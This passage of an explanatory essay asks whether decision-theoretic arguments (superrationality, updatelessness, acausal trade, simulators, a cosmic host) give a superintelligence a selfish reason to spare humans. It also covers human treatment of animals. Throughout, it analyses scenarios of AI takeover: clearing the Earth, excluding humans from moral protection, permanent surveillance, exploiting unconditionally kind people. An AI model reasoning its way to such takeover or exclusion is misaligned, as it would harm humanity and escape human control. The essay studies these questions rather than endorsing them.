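Oesterheld derives this for two players who can help each other, but the calculation is the same on a ladder for anyone who definitely has someone above them. In his example, the other player has an 80 per cent chance of doing whatever you do. P(C|C) is 0.8 and P(C|D) is 0.2, so cooperating is better if *b* is more than 5/3 of *c*. This holds with *b* = 5 and *c* = 2, where cooperating is worth 4 and defecting 3. If the other player had only a 65 per cent chance of matching you, cooperating would be worth 3.25 and defecting 3.75, so defecting would be better.

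This is the same test, *D* × *b* > *c*, where *D* is the difference in Oesterheld's brackets. Here the superintelligence's conduct is only evidence of how its successor will treat it, whereas when a successor rewards or punishes, that conduct influences the treatment. In Oesterheld's example, an evidential decision theorist would put *D* at 0.6. A causal decision theorist would put it at zero, and so would advise the superintelligence to defect however alike the two systems were.

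### When the strong meet the weak

Oesterheld's *Intergalactic relations* is the case closest to a superintelligence deciding what to do about humans. In it, you lead an advanced civilisation that has just found a primitive one. Its people still die of diseases you could cure instantly, and its defences are very weak compared with your weapons. Your advisers want you to destroy it and take its resources. But most civilisations hide, so nobody knows which is the strongest, and another may someday find yours just as weak.

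The primitive civilisation can't reward you for sparing it, and the stronger one may never hear that you did. Oesterheld still thinks you have good reason to ignore your advisers if the leaders of other civilisations reason enough like you. Advisers elsewhere are probably making the same argument to someone with power over you.

Making an exception for yourself wouldn't help, because others who reason the same way would make exceptions for themselves. Oesterheld imagines a player called Dennis who decides that the rational policy is to cooperate unless your name is Dennis. The other players have no special interest in Dennis, so a player called Dana who reasoned the same way would make an exception for Dana. Likewise, a superintelligence that found a clever reason why the rule didn't apply to humans should expect its superior to find an equally clever reason why the rule didn't apply to AI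 systems like the superintelligence.

### What if you know you are at the top?

In another version of the ladder, the players know their positions. Player 1 has nobody above her, so she gains nothing by giving and keeps the $2. Player 2 can predict this and keeps his $2 too, and so on down the line, as in a pension scheme with a known last generation. But no player in the ladder is waiting for a reward, so cooperation fails because the players can no longer hope that their own choice is a clue to the choice of the player above.

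Oesterheld suggests that human players lower down might avoid defecting by not thinking through what the players above them will do. Player 42 defects only because he has worked out what all 41 players above him will do. If he considered only that player 41 is in much the same position, he would give. But a superintelligence would probably see the whole chain of defections at once.

Slate Star Codex's *Cooperation Un-Veiled* (2014) uses an imagined society to show who would object to such a rule. People differ in strength, and when two meet, the stronger sometimes oppresses the weaker. A god enforces every agreement but otherwise doesn't intervene. Someone proposes a rule against oppression, and support for it depends on how much the strong gain from oppression and how much the weak lose.

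With the numbers used here, the oppressor gains 2 and the victim loses 5. If you are stronger than a fraction *x* of the population, then without the rule you can expect to gain 2*x* and lose 5(1 − *x*). You are better off with the rule if *x* is below 5/7, so everyone except the strongest 29 per cent should support it, and they could easily win a vote. But if people can refuse to join, and members are protected only from other members, the strongest 29 per cent stay out. The strongest remaining members then give up their chance to oppress the others and get no protection in return, because everyone stronger than them is outside the agreement. They leave too, and this continues until the agreement has no members.

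### Choosing before you know your place

An agent could avoid this if it were *updateless*, meaning that it keeps to the policy it would have chosen before learning its own position. Oesterheld explains the idea with an example in which a perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, the predictor asks you for $100. If it lands heads, the predictor gives you $10,000, but only if it predicts that you would have paid after tails. Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth $4,950 on average. Once you have seen tails, paying just costs you $100, but an updateless agent still pays because that was the better policy before the toss.

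The same reasoning works on the ladder. Suppose ten players each have an equal chance of being in any position. If they all always keep the $2, they each get $2. If they all always give, nine of the ten receive $5, for an average of $4.50. Making an exception for player 1, who has nobody above her, would gain her $2 but deprive player 2 of $5, lowering the average to $4.20. Someone who had to choose a policy before learning their position would therefore choose to give even at the top. If all the players are updateless and know this about one another, player 1 gives and the unravelling never starts.

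An updateless superintelligence would resemble someone behind Rawls's veil of ignorance, but it would not need to believe in fairness. It would follow the policy because it once had a selfish reason to adopt it.

But this reasoning requires a time when the superintelligence didn't know its position. A human-built AI might learn very early that it is far stronger than humans and that nothing stronger is in sight. If it learned this before it could make commitments, it would never have had a selfish reason to bind itself. Some philosophers and AI researchers think an agent should still act on the policy it would have wanted if it hadn't known its position, even if it always knew. Oesterheld mentions several arguments for this but considers them complicated and not well established.

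### Would a successor reason in the same way?

A superintelligence that accepts all this might still doubt that its successor thinks enough like it. CLR warns that sympathy for superrationality is only one small part of how a person reasons. Two people who both find it convincing may still be too different for one's choice to be much evidence about the other's, and pairs who are similar enough may be extremely rare. Oesterheld agrees that pairs of people on Earth usually don't meet the conditions.

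He instead applies the idea to the whole universe, which may contain so many agents that weak evidence about each of them adds up. If your cooperation made each of a billion agents 1 percentage point more likely to cooperate, you could expect 10 million more of them to cooperate.

A superintelligence that fears its successor can't rely on large numbers of agents in this way, because it cares only about the choice of the one system that will have power over it. If its own choice makes that system only 1 percentage point more likely to be kind, sparing humans is worthwhile only if the superintelligence gives up almost nothing to do so. It could count many more agents if it cared about what happens in distant galaxies and not only about its own survival.

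AI systems might be more alike than people are. Oesterheld thinks that two systems built on the same decision theory could match each other better than two humans who aren't copies, and successors often inherit much of their predecessors' design. But a very similar successor may also share the superintelligence's goals, in which case the superintelligence has less to fear from it. The argument therefore matters most when the successor reasons like the superintelligence but wants something else. CLR thinks this combination is quite possible, since people who agree about decision theory often have different values, and vice versa.

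The two systems must also be making equivalent decisions. CLR points out that it doesn't matter if one agent is choosing whether to press a red button and another a blue one, so long as the buttons do the same thing. But differences in what the agents stand to gain or lose may matter. A superintelligence could spare humans by leaving one planet alone, while its successor might have to give up a whole solar system to spare the superintelligence. Even if they reasoned identically, the first could easily decide that kindness was worthwhile and the second that it wasn't.

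This reasoning could also fail if a superintelligence knew too much about its successor. Oesterheld describes a postal worker with an excellent record for accuracy who reads the players' replies and tells you that 18 of the other 19 will defect. You no longer learn anything useful about their choices from your own, so you defect, and because he tells everyone much the same thing, nearly everyone defects. A superintelligence that had read its successor's code and knew what it would do would be in the same position, because sparing or killing humans wouldn't change what it expected from the successor. Updateless agents would again avoid the problem if they had committed before learning anything about each other.

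A related idea, *acausal trade*, doesn't require the two systems to be alike. Each predicts the other in detail and cooperates only if it finds that the other would cooperate on the same terms. Each may then have to predict the other's prediction of itself, in an endless loop, but Oesterheld cites work showing that programs that can read each other's code can sometimes avoid this and cooperate. A successor might be able to predict an older, simpler system, but it is less clear that the older system could predict a much more capable successor. If the successor set the terms, it might also ask for something other than kindness to humans.

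### An alliance that anyone can join

Some supporters of the rule have built these ideas into a broader argument about AI. Any superintelligence, however strong, might someday meet something stronger, such as a successor or an AI from another civilisation. It can protect itself against this by acting as a member of an alliance in which the strong protect the weak. It doesn't have to meet the other members first, because any rational agent could work out the terms. Since agents of any strength and with almost any goals can join, supporters expect the alliance to outgrow its rivals. Humans might get a small protected territory, which would require very little of a superintelligence's resources.

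This argument combines two motives, and a superintelligence could accept either one and reject the other. If stronger members protect newcomers because they can see that the newcomers were kind, the alliance relies on rewards and has all the same problems with judges and records. If they protect newcomers without checking, the alliance relies on superrationality, and the superintelligence has to believe that its own choice is good evidence about what the stronger members will choose.

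Critics doubt that such an alliance would hold together. Humans don't keep agreements with buffalo or mosquitoes, and it isn't obvious what would enforce an agreement across an even larger gap in power. Protecting a weak member could also take more resources than that member would ever contribute. And a civilisation that took everything it could might grow faster than one that spent resources on its weaker neighbours, and win when they met. Supporters reply that members could keep their protected territories small at first and put nearly everything else into growth and defence.

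The winner of such a contest is hard to predict and may depend on how common intelligent life is. If intelligent life is rare, a superintelligence would have few weaker beings to protect, so it would give up little by following the rule. But it would also be less likely ever to meet a stronger civilisation, which would weaken its reason for following the rule.

More recent supporters of Oesterheld's idea, who call it *evidential cooperation in large worlds*, point out that a superintelligence's choice is evidence about agents that share its goals as well as about agents that don't. If it wants paperclips and decides to seize everything it can, then other paperclip-makers that think like it are probably seizing everything too, which is good from its point of view. Cooperation is worthwhile only if its choice is strong enough evidence about agents with *different* goals to outweigh that benefit.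 Nobody knows whether it is, and supporters disagree about the likely ratio between the two kinds of evidence. Some also suspect that humans can do little to improve their own prospects in this way, because human choices are the weakest evidence about the choices of the systems most able to help them.

Oesterheld recommends making sure that future AI systems reason well about decision theory, so that they can discover superrational cooperation for themselves. He prefers this to building in a finished compromise, partly because an AI that reasoned its way to cooperation could drop it if it found nobody else to cooperate with. He thinks the AI's own goals would still matter, since they would affect what any compromise looked like. This approach also wouldn't guarantee that the AI helped humans, because he thinks superrational agents can leave out anyone who doesn't reason as they do.

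A superintelligence could accept every step of Oesterheld's reasoning and still take over the planet if it was sure that no other agent was more intelligent and had made no commitments before finding this out. The argument is more likely to work on a superintelligence that doesn't know where it ranks.

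## Does it matter that a superintelligence cannot be sure it has no superiors?

A superintelligence might be able to prevent a successor, but a superior might already exist. The two main candidates are beings who run our world as a computer simulation and civilisations elsewhere in the universe that are much older than ours. Either might be watching how a superintelligence treats humans, and might reward or punish it. Even the last system in the chain, which has no successor to fear, could therefore have a selfish reason to be kind to humans.

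### Simulators

Bostrom argued in *Are We Living in a Computer Simulation?* (2003) that at least one of three claims is true. Either nearly all civilisations like ours die out before they can run detailed simulations of their ancestors, or nearly all those that could run many such simulations choose not to, or we are almost certainly in a simulation. If the first two claims are false, simulated people greatly outnumber unsimulated people. If there were one original history and 999 simulations that felt the same from inside, someone with no other evidence should put the chance of living in the original at one in 1,000. Bostrom didn't claim to know which of the three claims is true.

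A superintelligence could apply this reasoning to itself. In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom discussed this as a possible way to control an AI and called it "anthropic capture". *Superintelligence 13*, part of a reading guide to the book, describes an AI that thinks it may be in a simulation and so tries to behave in ways its simulators would reward.

Simulators could be better judges than successors. A successor may have to rely on records that the superintelligence has faked, whereas simulators could inspect everything that happened. But they would still need a reason to care about humans, and Bostrom (2024) notes in *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host* that the purpose of a simulation may require them not to interfere. They might also switch the simulation off once they had learned what they wanted, before giving out any rewards.

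Simulators might care about humans because they suspect that they are in a simulation too. Lincoln Cannon, an American writer who connects Mormon theology with the idea that technology could make people superhuman, has used this idea to argue for faith in God. *New God Argument Version 4.0* (Cannon, 2026) lists earlier forms of the argument, one of which is very close to the Meta-Golden Rule. Its premise is that advanced civilisations probably create many worlds like those in their own past, and its conclusion is that whoever created our world probably treats us at least as kindly as it thinks its own creator, if it has one, should treat it. This version has a familiar gap, since a civilisation can have firm views about what its creator owes it and still neglect the worlds it creates.

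### The older brother

The blogger Scott Alexander imagined an older superior in a short story, Slate Star Codex's *[REPOST] The Demiurge’s Older Brother* (2017). A superintelligence called 9-tsiak wakes up more than two billion years ago, wanting only to maximise a quantity called A. The universe is already 12.8 billion years old, so 9-tsiak is almost certainly not the first superintelligence. Any rival even a few days older would have an unbeatable lead and would probably destroy it. 9-tsiak can't win, but it could build weapons terrible enough to bargain for good terms of surrender. It simulates the oldest superintelligence, the being it fears most, and negotiates with the simulation instead of waiting.

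This "Older Brother" is frightened too. Only one superintelligence can be the first, and none can know when it wakes up that it is, so the oldest also began by working out how to surrender. He asks 9-tsiak to imagine two similar civilisations a thousand light years apart. When one produces a superintelligence, the other may already have produced a stronger one, but the news wouldn't have arrived yet. Each superintelligence has a 50 per cent chance of being the weaker and losing everything. Both do better if they agree, without any contact, that the stronger will protect the weaker's values as long as this isn't too inconvenient. They could merge their goals into a compromise, or the stronger could leave the weaker alone in its own star system.

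So far the agreement protects only superintelligences. Older Brother then asks 9-tsiak to spare the biological civilisation that would create him, in case he doesn't exist yet. 9-tsiak answers that beings who don't exist have no leverage. Older Brother replies that if he does exist, he will destroy any superintelligence that hasn't made this promise. 9-tsiak objects that Older Brother would then have no reason to carry out the threat, since his existence would no longer depend on his makers' survival.

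Older Brother answers with a puzzle called Parfit's hitchhiker. A driver finds a man stranded in the desert and will take him to town only if she can see that he will pay her when they arrive. Once he is safe, he gains nothing by paying, but only someone who would pay anyway gets the ride. Older Brother is updateless in the same way, so he would carry out his threat. 9-tsiak gives in, promising to leave every inhabited system untouched and to hide its own engineering. This is Alexander's playful explanation of why we see no aliens.

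Commenters on Slate Star Codex raised several objections. One pointed out that nothing a superintelligence decides about this promise can undo its creation. It might do better to make peace with the rivals it meets and conquer younger species before those species build more rivals. Another thought that no sane AI would let a rival expand if that rival had vowed to attack anyone who hadn't made promises to imaginary beings. An updateless agent could accept the first point and still keep the promise, but the story gives other agents little reason to become updateless.

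The promise also doesn't clearly cover humans. It protects species that haven't yet built a superintelligence, but humans facing their own superintelligence would already have built one. They would be covered only if they might build another, and that possibility would also be one of the superintelligence's best reasons to get rid of them. A general agreement that the strong protect the weak, as in Oesterheld's case of the two civilisations, would cover humans more easily.

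### What might older civilisations be like?

Alexander's superintelligences are kind to weaker ones because each fears being weak itself. Cannon's current argument relies on balanced power instead. He assumes one of three things is true: humans will probably go extinct before becoming a superhuman civilisation, the civilisation they become will probably concentrate its power in a singleton, or superhuman civilisations would probably be more compassionate than we are. He assumes the first two are false and concludes that the third is true. He presents the argument as a reason for trust but says it doesn't prove compassion.

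In *New God Argument Version 3.4*, Cannon (2019) accepts the orthogonality thesis but points out that nearly every goal requires resources, so agents with different goals will meet and must fight or cooperate. He argues that agents of roughly equal power are more likely to cooperate, and that they need to cooperate more to survive as they become more able to destroy one another. He calls this behaviour "compassion", meaning only that agents help others achieve their goals, or at least don't thwart them, whatever they feel.

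This might explain why superhuman beings are gentle with one another, but not why they would be gentle with us. Cannon himself writes that it is hard or impossible to predict whether a much more powerful agent will cooperate with a weaker one or conquer it. That applies both to a superintelligence facing humans and to an older civilisation facing a new superintelligence.

*Cooperative Evolutionary Pressure and Diminishing Returns Might Explain the Fermi Paradox* (Vallstrom, 2026) gives another reason to expect kindness from old civilisations, including those in which AI has replaced its makers. (The Fermi paradox is the puzzle of why we see no aliens in such a large and old universe.) Vallstrom treats morality as evolved solutions to problems of cooperation. When a hunter-gatherer makes a large kill, the last part of the meat is worth little to her but could save an unlucky neighbour, who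 may save her next month. The more an agent already has, the less it gives up by sharing. Vallstrom therefore expects cooperation to increase with wealth and safety, and argues that AI systems would be under similar evolutionary pressure. Old civilisations might also have little to gain from colonising whole galaxies, which would explain why they haven't come here.

The lucky hunter shares with someone who could have been lucky instead. A superintelligence and humans will never swap places, so the example supports kindness between equals better than kindness to the weak. Vallstrom's evidence also comes from humans, and it is mixed. In one experiment he cites, wealthy people returned misdelivered money more often than poor people did. But in dictator games, where one player alone decides how to split a sum with another, people tend to give away a smaller share as the sum grows.

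Whether returns diminish also depends on what an agent wants. Bostrom observes that humans would much prefer one galaxy for certain to a 1 per cent chance of 100 galaxies. An AI that values each extra paperclip as much as the last would be indifferent. A reader of Alexander's story noted that such an AI would prefer a 50.001 per cent chance of the whole universe to a guaranteed half, so it might well choose to fight.

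Bostrom makes the most general case for taking unseen superiors seriously. He calls them the "cosmic host" and thinks they probably exist, because they could exist in several independent ways: we may be in a simulation, the universe may be infinite, there may be other universes, or there may be a god. The host may have norms, which a new superintelligence would have moral and prudential reasons to respect. The host could influence agents even in places it can't reach, by predicting what they will do and adjusting its behaviour elsewhere in ways they care about.

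But those norms might not favour humans. Bostrom warns that an exclusive focus on the welfare of humans and other earthly beings could be objectionable from the host's point of view. He lists ways the norms might weigh different parties, including one vote per person, one vote per civilisation, one vote per joule of free energy, and more votes for the powerful. Humans would count for almost nothing under the last two. *What can we say about the cosmic host* also argues that the assumptions about alien and AI motives behind Bostrom's idea need better grounding, and that the idea may be mostly unfalsifiable.

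### A chance of one in a million

Unseen superiors might matter even if they are unlikely to care about humans, because sparing humans could take so few resources. Suppose it takes a millionth of a superintelligence's resources, while mistreatment by a superior would deprive it of everything it has. If everything it has counts as 1, *b* is 1 and *c* is 0.000001. The test *D* × *b* > *c* is then met if *D* is more than one in a million.

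The actual sacrifice could be even smaller. Earth receives less than a billionth of the Sun's light, so a superintelligence that collected the rest would lose very little energy by letting that part through. Even an AI that wanted only to make as many paperclips as possible could find this worthwhile, because although it might fight for the second half of the universe, it wouldn't risk losing everything to gain another millionth.

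As with successors, however, *D* is a net figure. Let *r* be the chance of a superior who will treat the superintelligence well only if it spares humans, and *k* the chance of one who will treat it well only if it doesn't, perhaps because that superior admires ruthlessness or punishes waste. Assuming that at most one of these superiors will decide the superintelligence's fate,

*D* = *r* − *k*.

The table gives every figure in millionths.

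| Superior rewards sparing humans (*r*) | Superior punishes it (*k*) | *D* | Net gain after paying *c* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 0 | −1 |
| 3 | 5 | −2 | −3 |

In the third row, the effects of the two kinds of superior cancel out, and the superintelligence wastes a millionth of its resources. In the fourth row, the possibility of a superior is a reason to harm humans.

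### The many-gods objection

The seventeenth-century French mathematician Blaise Pascal argued that it is prudent to believe in God even if God's existence is uncertain, because a believer risks little and may gain an eternity of happiness. Denis Diderot replied that an imam could reason the same way. If several gods are possible and each punishes the followers of the others, you can't decide which one to worship by the size of the reward. Philosophers call this the many-gods objection.

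A superintelligence has the same problem. Its simulators might be testing whether it spares its makers. They might instead be comparing designs for solar collectors, playing a video game in which humans are the enemy, or looking for the AI that is best at winning wars. It can't tell from inside what the simulation is for. An older civilisation might regard a preserve full of humans as a kindness, a waste, or a nursery for future competitors.

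One reply is that few of these superiors would punish mercy itself. A simulator comparing solar collectors would hardly notice a loss of one part in a million, so such a simulator adds to neither *r* nor *k*. Anyone who simulates an AI's rise to power over its makers may well want to know how it will treat them. If the simulators make AI themselves, they presumably hope for mercy. By Alexander's and Cannon's arguments, superiors who fear superiors of their own also have a reason to favour kindness.

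These are reasons to think that *r* is larger than *k*, but they are hard to turn into numbers. Suppose the superintelligence guesses that *r* is 10 per cent and *k* is 9 per cent. *D* is then 0.01, ten thousand times the minimum needed to justify sparing humans. If it swaps the two guesses, it has an equally strong reason to destroy them. Because sparing humans would sacrifice so little, the decision depends almost entirely on which guess is larger. Humans' survival would then rest on the superintelligence's opinion about what beings it has never met would prefer.

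Even a superior that rewards good treatment of humans may have its own idea of what good treatment is. It might judge by what humans want, as in Haley's metalaw, or by what it would want in their place.

### Could it rule out a superior?

The motive may last only as long as the uncertainty does. Bostrom points out that some prudential reasons for respecting cosmic norms depend on particular kinds of uncertainty, which a better-informed civilisation may no longer have. A superintelligence that searched the sky for a million years and found no others might conclude that it was the oldest.

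It would struggle to become certain enough, though. Light from a civilisation a thousand light years away takes a thousand years to arrive, so the sky always shows the past, and older civilisations might be hiding. Simulators would be even harder to rule out by looking at the sky, because they could have made it look empty. If sparing humans requires a millionth of the superintelligence's resources, *D* would have to fall below one in a million before it could ignore them. It could get *D* that low without proving that no superior exists, by concluding that any superior was too distant ever to reach it, or that kind and ruthless ones were equally likely.

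### Tiny chances and real paperclips

A superintelligence might also ignore very small probabilities, as people do when they go outside despite the risk of being hit by a meteorite. Some philosophers think it is rational to treat a sufficiently small chance as zero, because an agent that doesn't can be manipulated by anyone who describes a large enough reward or threat. Developers would have good reason to build an AI that couldn't be manipulated in this way.

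Bostrom would presumably reply that the chance isn't tiny, since he thinks a cosmic host probably exists. But a superior gives the superintelligence a reason to treat humans well only if that superior cares how it treats them and will act on this, which is much less likely than there being a superior of some kind. If the superintelligence ignored any chance below one in 10,000, say, a net chance of one in a million would not affect its decision.

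A superintelligence might also care only about worlds that nobody is simulating. For example, an AI that values only real paperclips may believe that 999 of every 1,000 systems in its apparent situation are in simulations. But if nothing it does in a simulation affects the number of real paperclips, it can disregard those cases and act as if it were the one original. It would then clear the Earth if that produced more real paperclips, however likely it thought it was to be in a simulation.

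Simulators could get round this by rewarding the AI in the outside world. They might make a few real paperclips for each AI that passed their test, though the AI would have to believe they would do it. An AI that wants to survive is easier to influence. One reader of Alexander's story said that threats against a simulated copy of him couldn't move him unless he cared about the copy, but an AI that may be the copy has a reason to care. Older civilisations share the real world with the superintelligence, so this objection doesn't apply to them.

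An AI that does value simulated worlds may have less to gain from clearing the Earth. Tomasik (2016) argues in *How the Simulation Argument Dampens Future Fanaticism* that the simulation argument gives the short-term effects of our actions more weight relative to their effects over billions of years. If the simulation might stop next week, it is less attractive to turn the planet into factories whose benefits would come in a thousand years.

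### When sparing humans is dangerous

The figure of a millionth covers only the resources humans would use. Humans who have built one superintelligence might build another, and the second could take everything from the first. If sparing humans created a 1 in 1,000 chance of that, the first superintelligence's expected loss would be about a thousandth of its resources instead of a millionth. *D* would then have to be about a thousand times larger.

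The superintelligence could reduce the risk without killing anyone, by watching every computer and keeping humans away from chip factories. This would probably take little effort for a being with the resources of a solar system. It would then give up less by sparing humans, but they would have to live under permanent supervision, and a superior that rewards kindness might not count that as treating them well.

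## Could a superintelligence follow the rule and still leave humans out?

A superintelligence could accept the Meta-Golden Rule and still harm humans if it decided that they weren't among the inferiors it had to treat well. People often limit their own moral rules in this way. Many who believe in the Golden Rule eat chicken without feeling that they are breaking it, because they never thought it covered chickens.

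Vinge's wording leaves open which inferiors count. A superintelligence might apply the rule to every sentient being, meaning any that can have good or bad experiences. It might instead apply it only to beings above some level of ability, only to AI systems, or only to beings that follow the rule themselves. Humans are certain to be included only if the rule covers all sentient beings.

### A line based on ability

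A superintelligence can test each version by asking how it would fare if its successor used the same version. Suppose humans have an ability of 1, the first superintelligence 10, its successor 100 and the system after that 1,000.

If the system at 10 protects only those at its own level or above, it leaves humans out. But if the system at 100 does the same, it leaves out the system at 10, which then doesn't get the protection it hopes for. This policy also doesn't really follow the Meta-Golden Rule, because a system that adopts it never protects anyone weaker than itself.

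A more generous system might protect everyone with at least a tenth of its own ability. The system at 10 would then protect humans, and the system at 100 would protect the one at 10. But the system at 1,000 would protect only those at 100 or above, so the first superintelligence would lose its protection after two steps. Lowering the threshold to a hundredth would keep it safe from the system at 1,000, but not from one at 10,000. With any fixed fraction, a long enough chain of successors would leave the system that chose it unprotected.

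A fixed number avoids this problem. If every system protects those with an ability of at least 5, the first superintelligence is always protected and humans never are. But a successor might copy the reason for the number instead of the number itself. If the first superintelligence picked 5 because that threshold conveniently included it, a successor that thought the same way might pick 50 and exclude it.

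So the threshold is safe only if later systems would accept the reason for it. Perhaps only beings that can show others their source code can make fully reliable agreements, in which case humans would fall short and every later AI system might qualify. More familiar thresholds, such as being able to plan ahead or make a promise, would include humans.

Philosophers have a similar argument about animals. People usually justify humans' special moral status by their rationality, and Bauer and Svolba's *Justice at the Margins* discusses an objection called the challenge of marginal cases. A newborn baby is no more rational than many animals. If moral status depends on rationality, the baby loses its protection, and lowering the standard to include the baby would include those animals too. A superintelligence could have marginal cases of its own. If it wanted to protect early versions of itself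 that were no more capable than humans, it would need a reason that didn't also apply to humans.

### A line around AI

A superintelligence could follow the rule and still leave humans out by protecting only AI systems. The system at 100 would then protect the one at 10, the system at 1,000 would protect both, and none of them would protect humans. Basing protection on any other feature that the superintelligence shares with its successors but not with humans, such as running on computer chips, would also exclude humans.

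A selfish superintelligence might prefer this to protecting all sentient beings. Nobody knows whether AI systems can feel anything. If the superintelligence can't, a successor that protected only sentient beings would protect humans but not the superintelligence. Even if it can, it might fail to convince its successor of that. The superintelligence would be safer if its successor also protected beings whose sentience was uncertain, as Van Belle expects advanced beings to do.

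However, its successor might draw a narrower line. Humans would have designed the first superintelligence, at least in part. A later system could protect only systems that AI had designed without human help, which would exclude the first superintelligence along with humans. Whether an AI-only line is safe for the first superintelligence therefore depends on whether its successor adopts that same line or the habit of drawing whatever line suits itself.

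Suppose the superintelligence sees a 10 per cent chance that its successor will leave it out if it leaves out humans, and no chance if it includes them. *D* is then 0.1, and with *b* = 5, including humans is worth 0.5. That would justify leaving them a small preserve if *c* is 0.05, but not if *c* is 2.

### Leaving out those who don't cooperate

Oesterheld thinks a superrational agent can safely leave out agents who don't cooperate superrationally at all. Every superrational cooperator knows this exclusion will never apply to her, so she loses nothing if her choice is evidence that others will exclude the same agents.

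He considers any stricter limit risky, because other cooperators would probably look for exclusions that suited them too. Similarly, he says that ignoring cooperators whose goals are hard to accommodate makes it more likely that someone else will leave you out in some other way.

By this standard, a superintelligence can safely limit the rule to AIs only if no human is a superrational cooperator. If some humans are, it has excluded cooperators for convenience, and it should worry that its successor might exclude it for the same reason.

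| Whom the system at 10 protects | Does this include humans? | Would a successor with the same policy protect the system at 10? |
|---|---|---|
| All sentient beings | Yes | Yes, if it is sentient |
| Those at its own level or above | No | No |
| Those with at least a tenth of its ability | Yes | Yes, but the system at 1,000 wouldn't |
| Those with an ability of at least 5 | No | Yes |
| AI systems | No | Yes |
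| Those that follow the rule | Only if they count as followers | Yes, if it counts as a follower |

If the line for who counts rises with the ability of whoever draws it, a superintelligence's successors will sooner or later exclude it. A fixed line avoids this problem as long as successors keep to it rather than replace it with a more convenient one. The test therefore gives a superintelligence a reason not to exclude humans simply for being weaker than itself, but the superintelligence could still exclude them for not being AI or for not following the rule.

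### Would humans count as cooperators?

Oesterheld would not exclude humans for being unable to repay a favour, but he sets other conditions. Cooperators must care about the state of the world, not only their own actions or feelings. Others must be able to work out what the cooperators want, and there must be something to gain from a compromise.

Most people would probably meet these conditions. In a survey of philosophers that Oesterheld cites, only 23.6 per cent called themselves consequentialists, who judge acts by their results. But 68.2 per cent said they would divert a runaway trolley so that it killed one person instead of five. Results evidently matter to many of the others.

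Humans might fail the test because of how they reason. Most people who played Hofstadter's game defected. The physicist Sidney Nagel lost sleep because he wanted to cooperate but couldn't justify it, and he defected. The philosopher Daniel Dennett cooperated, but only because he would rather be the person who bought the Brooklyn Bridge than the person who sold it. Hofstadter counted this among the wrong reasons for cooperating. A superintelligence that applied the test strictly might find that very few humans pass.

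Being kind to the weak regardless of what anyone else does might not help, because it isn't superrational reasoning. In a footnote on acausal trade, Oesterheld remarks that an agent would do even better if it could defect against those who cooperate unconditionally. A superintelligence that acted on this remark would exploit humans who are unconditionally kind.

A superintelligence might use a looser test and include anyone who treats weaker beings well, whatever their reasons. How humans treat animals would be the obvious evidence, but whether it counts against them depends on which weaker beings the rule covers. Killing a chicken for a sandwich breaks the rule if it covers all sentient beings, but not if it covers only those who follow it, because chickens don't follow moral rules. In the second case, humans could truthfully say they had never mistreated an animal the rule covers, but that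 wouldn't prove much, because no animal has ever followed the rule.

### How humans treat animals

According to Faunalytics' *Global Animal Slaughter Statistics & Charts* (2026), which uses United Nations data, people slaughtered about 87.9 billion land animals for food in 2024, or about 11 for every person alive. That was about 1.85 per cent more than in 2023, while the human population grew by 0.87 per cent. Most of the animals were chickens. Our World in Data's *More than 80 billion land animals are slaughtered for meat every year* shows that the number has risen continuously for 60 years. These totals leave out some animals, such as the male chicks that egg producers kill. Most of the animals live in factory farms, according to Our World in Data's *Animal Welfare*.

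The United Nations records fish by the tonne, so researchers have to estimate their number from average weights. *Estimating global numbers of farmed fishes killed for food annually* (Mood, Lara and colleagues, 2023) puts the number of farmed fish killed in 2019 at 124 billion, with a range of 78 to 171 billion, nine times the number in 1990. Our World in Data also cites a lower estimate of 77 billion. *Estimating global numbers of fishes caught from the wild annually* (Mood and Brooke, 2024) puts the wild catch at between 1.1 and 2.2 trillion fish a year on average from 2000 to 2019, some of them used for bait or animal feed.

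A superintelligence that protected all sentient beings might therefore want to stop humans from killing most of these animals. Humans would be safe under this version of the rule, but they couldn't keep living as they do now.

Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, points out that cruelty to animals is a crime in most countries and a felony in every US state. But these laws typically exempt farm animals.

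More recent laws cover a wider range of species. The UK's *Animal Welfare (Sentience) Act 2022* recognises as sentient all vertebrates except humans, as well as cephalopods, such as octopuses, and decapods, such as crabs and lobsters. Ministers can add other invertebrates if both Houses of Parliament approve. Jowitt (2022), in *Some Thoughts on the Animal Welfare (Sentience) Act 2022*, calls the Act's name misleading because the Act covers a limited list of animals, not every sentient one.

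Researchers who advised the government had found much more evidence of sentience in octopuses and crabs than in shrimps, partly because scientists had hardly studied shrimps. They recommended including all cephalopods and decapods, so that no species would go unprotected just because nobody had studied it. Van Belle cites the Act as an example of such precaution.

However, the Act doesn't ban any way of treating animals. It set up a committee that can report on whether the government has had "all due regard" to the effects of its policies on animal welfare. A minister must respond within three months but needn't follow the committee's recommendations, which must respect religious rites, cultural traditions and regional heritage. SeafoodSource's *UK's animal welfare law not expected to have impact on shellfish* forecast little change for the seafood trade.

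In December 2025 the government published a broader animal welfare strategy for England. A summary by Defra, the department responsible for farming, lists plans to move away from colony cages for hens and farrowing crates for pigs (*Animal Welfare Strategy for England published*, 2025). Fish Farmer's *England announces intention to improve farmed fish welfare* reports that the government also promised guidance stating that boiling decapods alive is not an acceptable way to kill them.

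Semafor's *England will ban boiling lobsters alive* (2025) described this as a coming ban, but The Staff Canteen's *UK government maintains plan to end boiling of live crustaceans* notes that the strategy neither introduced a ban nor set a date for one. Boiling lobsters alive may already be illegal. UK Human Rights Blog's *Decapod Crustaceans under the Law* (2026) describes a letter arguing that the practice breaks existing slaughter rules because it causes suffering that cooks could avoid with other methods.

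### Do the strong ignore the rule, or does concern widen?

The way humans treat animals might suggest that the strong mostly ignore the rule. Humans kill more animals almost every year, and their cruelty laws leave out most of the animals they keep. Yet in a 2018 survey cited by Open Philanthropy, between 62 and 79 per cent of people in the United States, Brazil, India and Russia agreed that animals used for food feel pain about as much as humans do. A superintelligence might likewise understand human suffering perfectly and keep causing it.

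Few people work on reducing the harms of factory farming. *Factory farming*, by the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, estimates that about 3,000 people and $400 million are devoted to it. The money comes to less than half a cent for each land animal killed in a year. The organisation expects the problem to get worse in the short term.

A more hopeful interpretation is that concern widens as knowledge and wealth grow. Van Belle notes that debates about animal sentience at first focused on mammals, then gradually took in other vertebrates and some invertebrates. *Vegans are down, animals are up* claims that belief in animal rights is more popular than at any time in American history, even though people keep eating meat. It argues that this is because people rarely consult their moral beliefs when they shop. Our World in Data also reports that most people in surveys around the world find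 common farming practices unacceptable, even where they eat a lot of meat. If this interpretation is right, behaviour may catch up with belief once kindness becomes easier, for example through a cheap and convincing substitute for meat.

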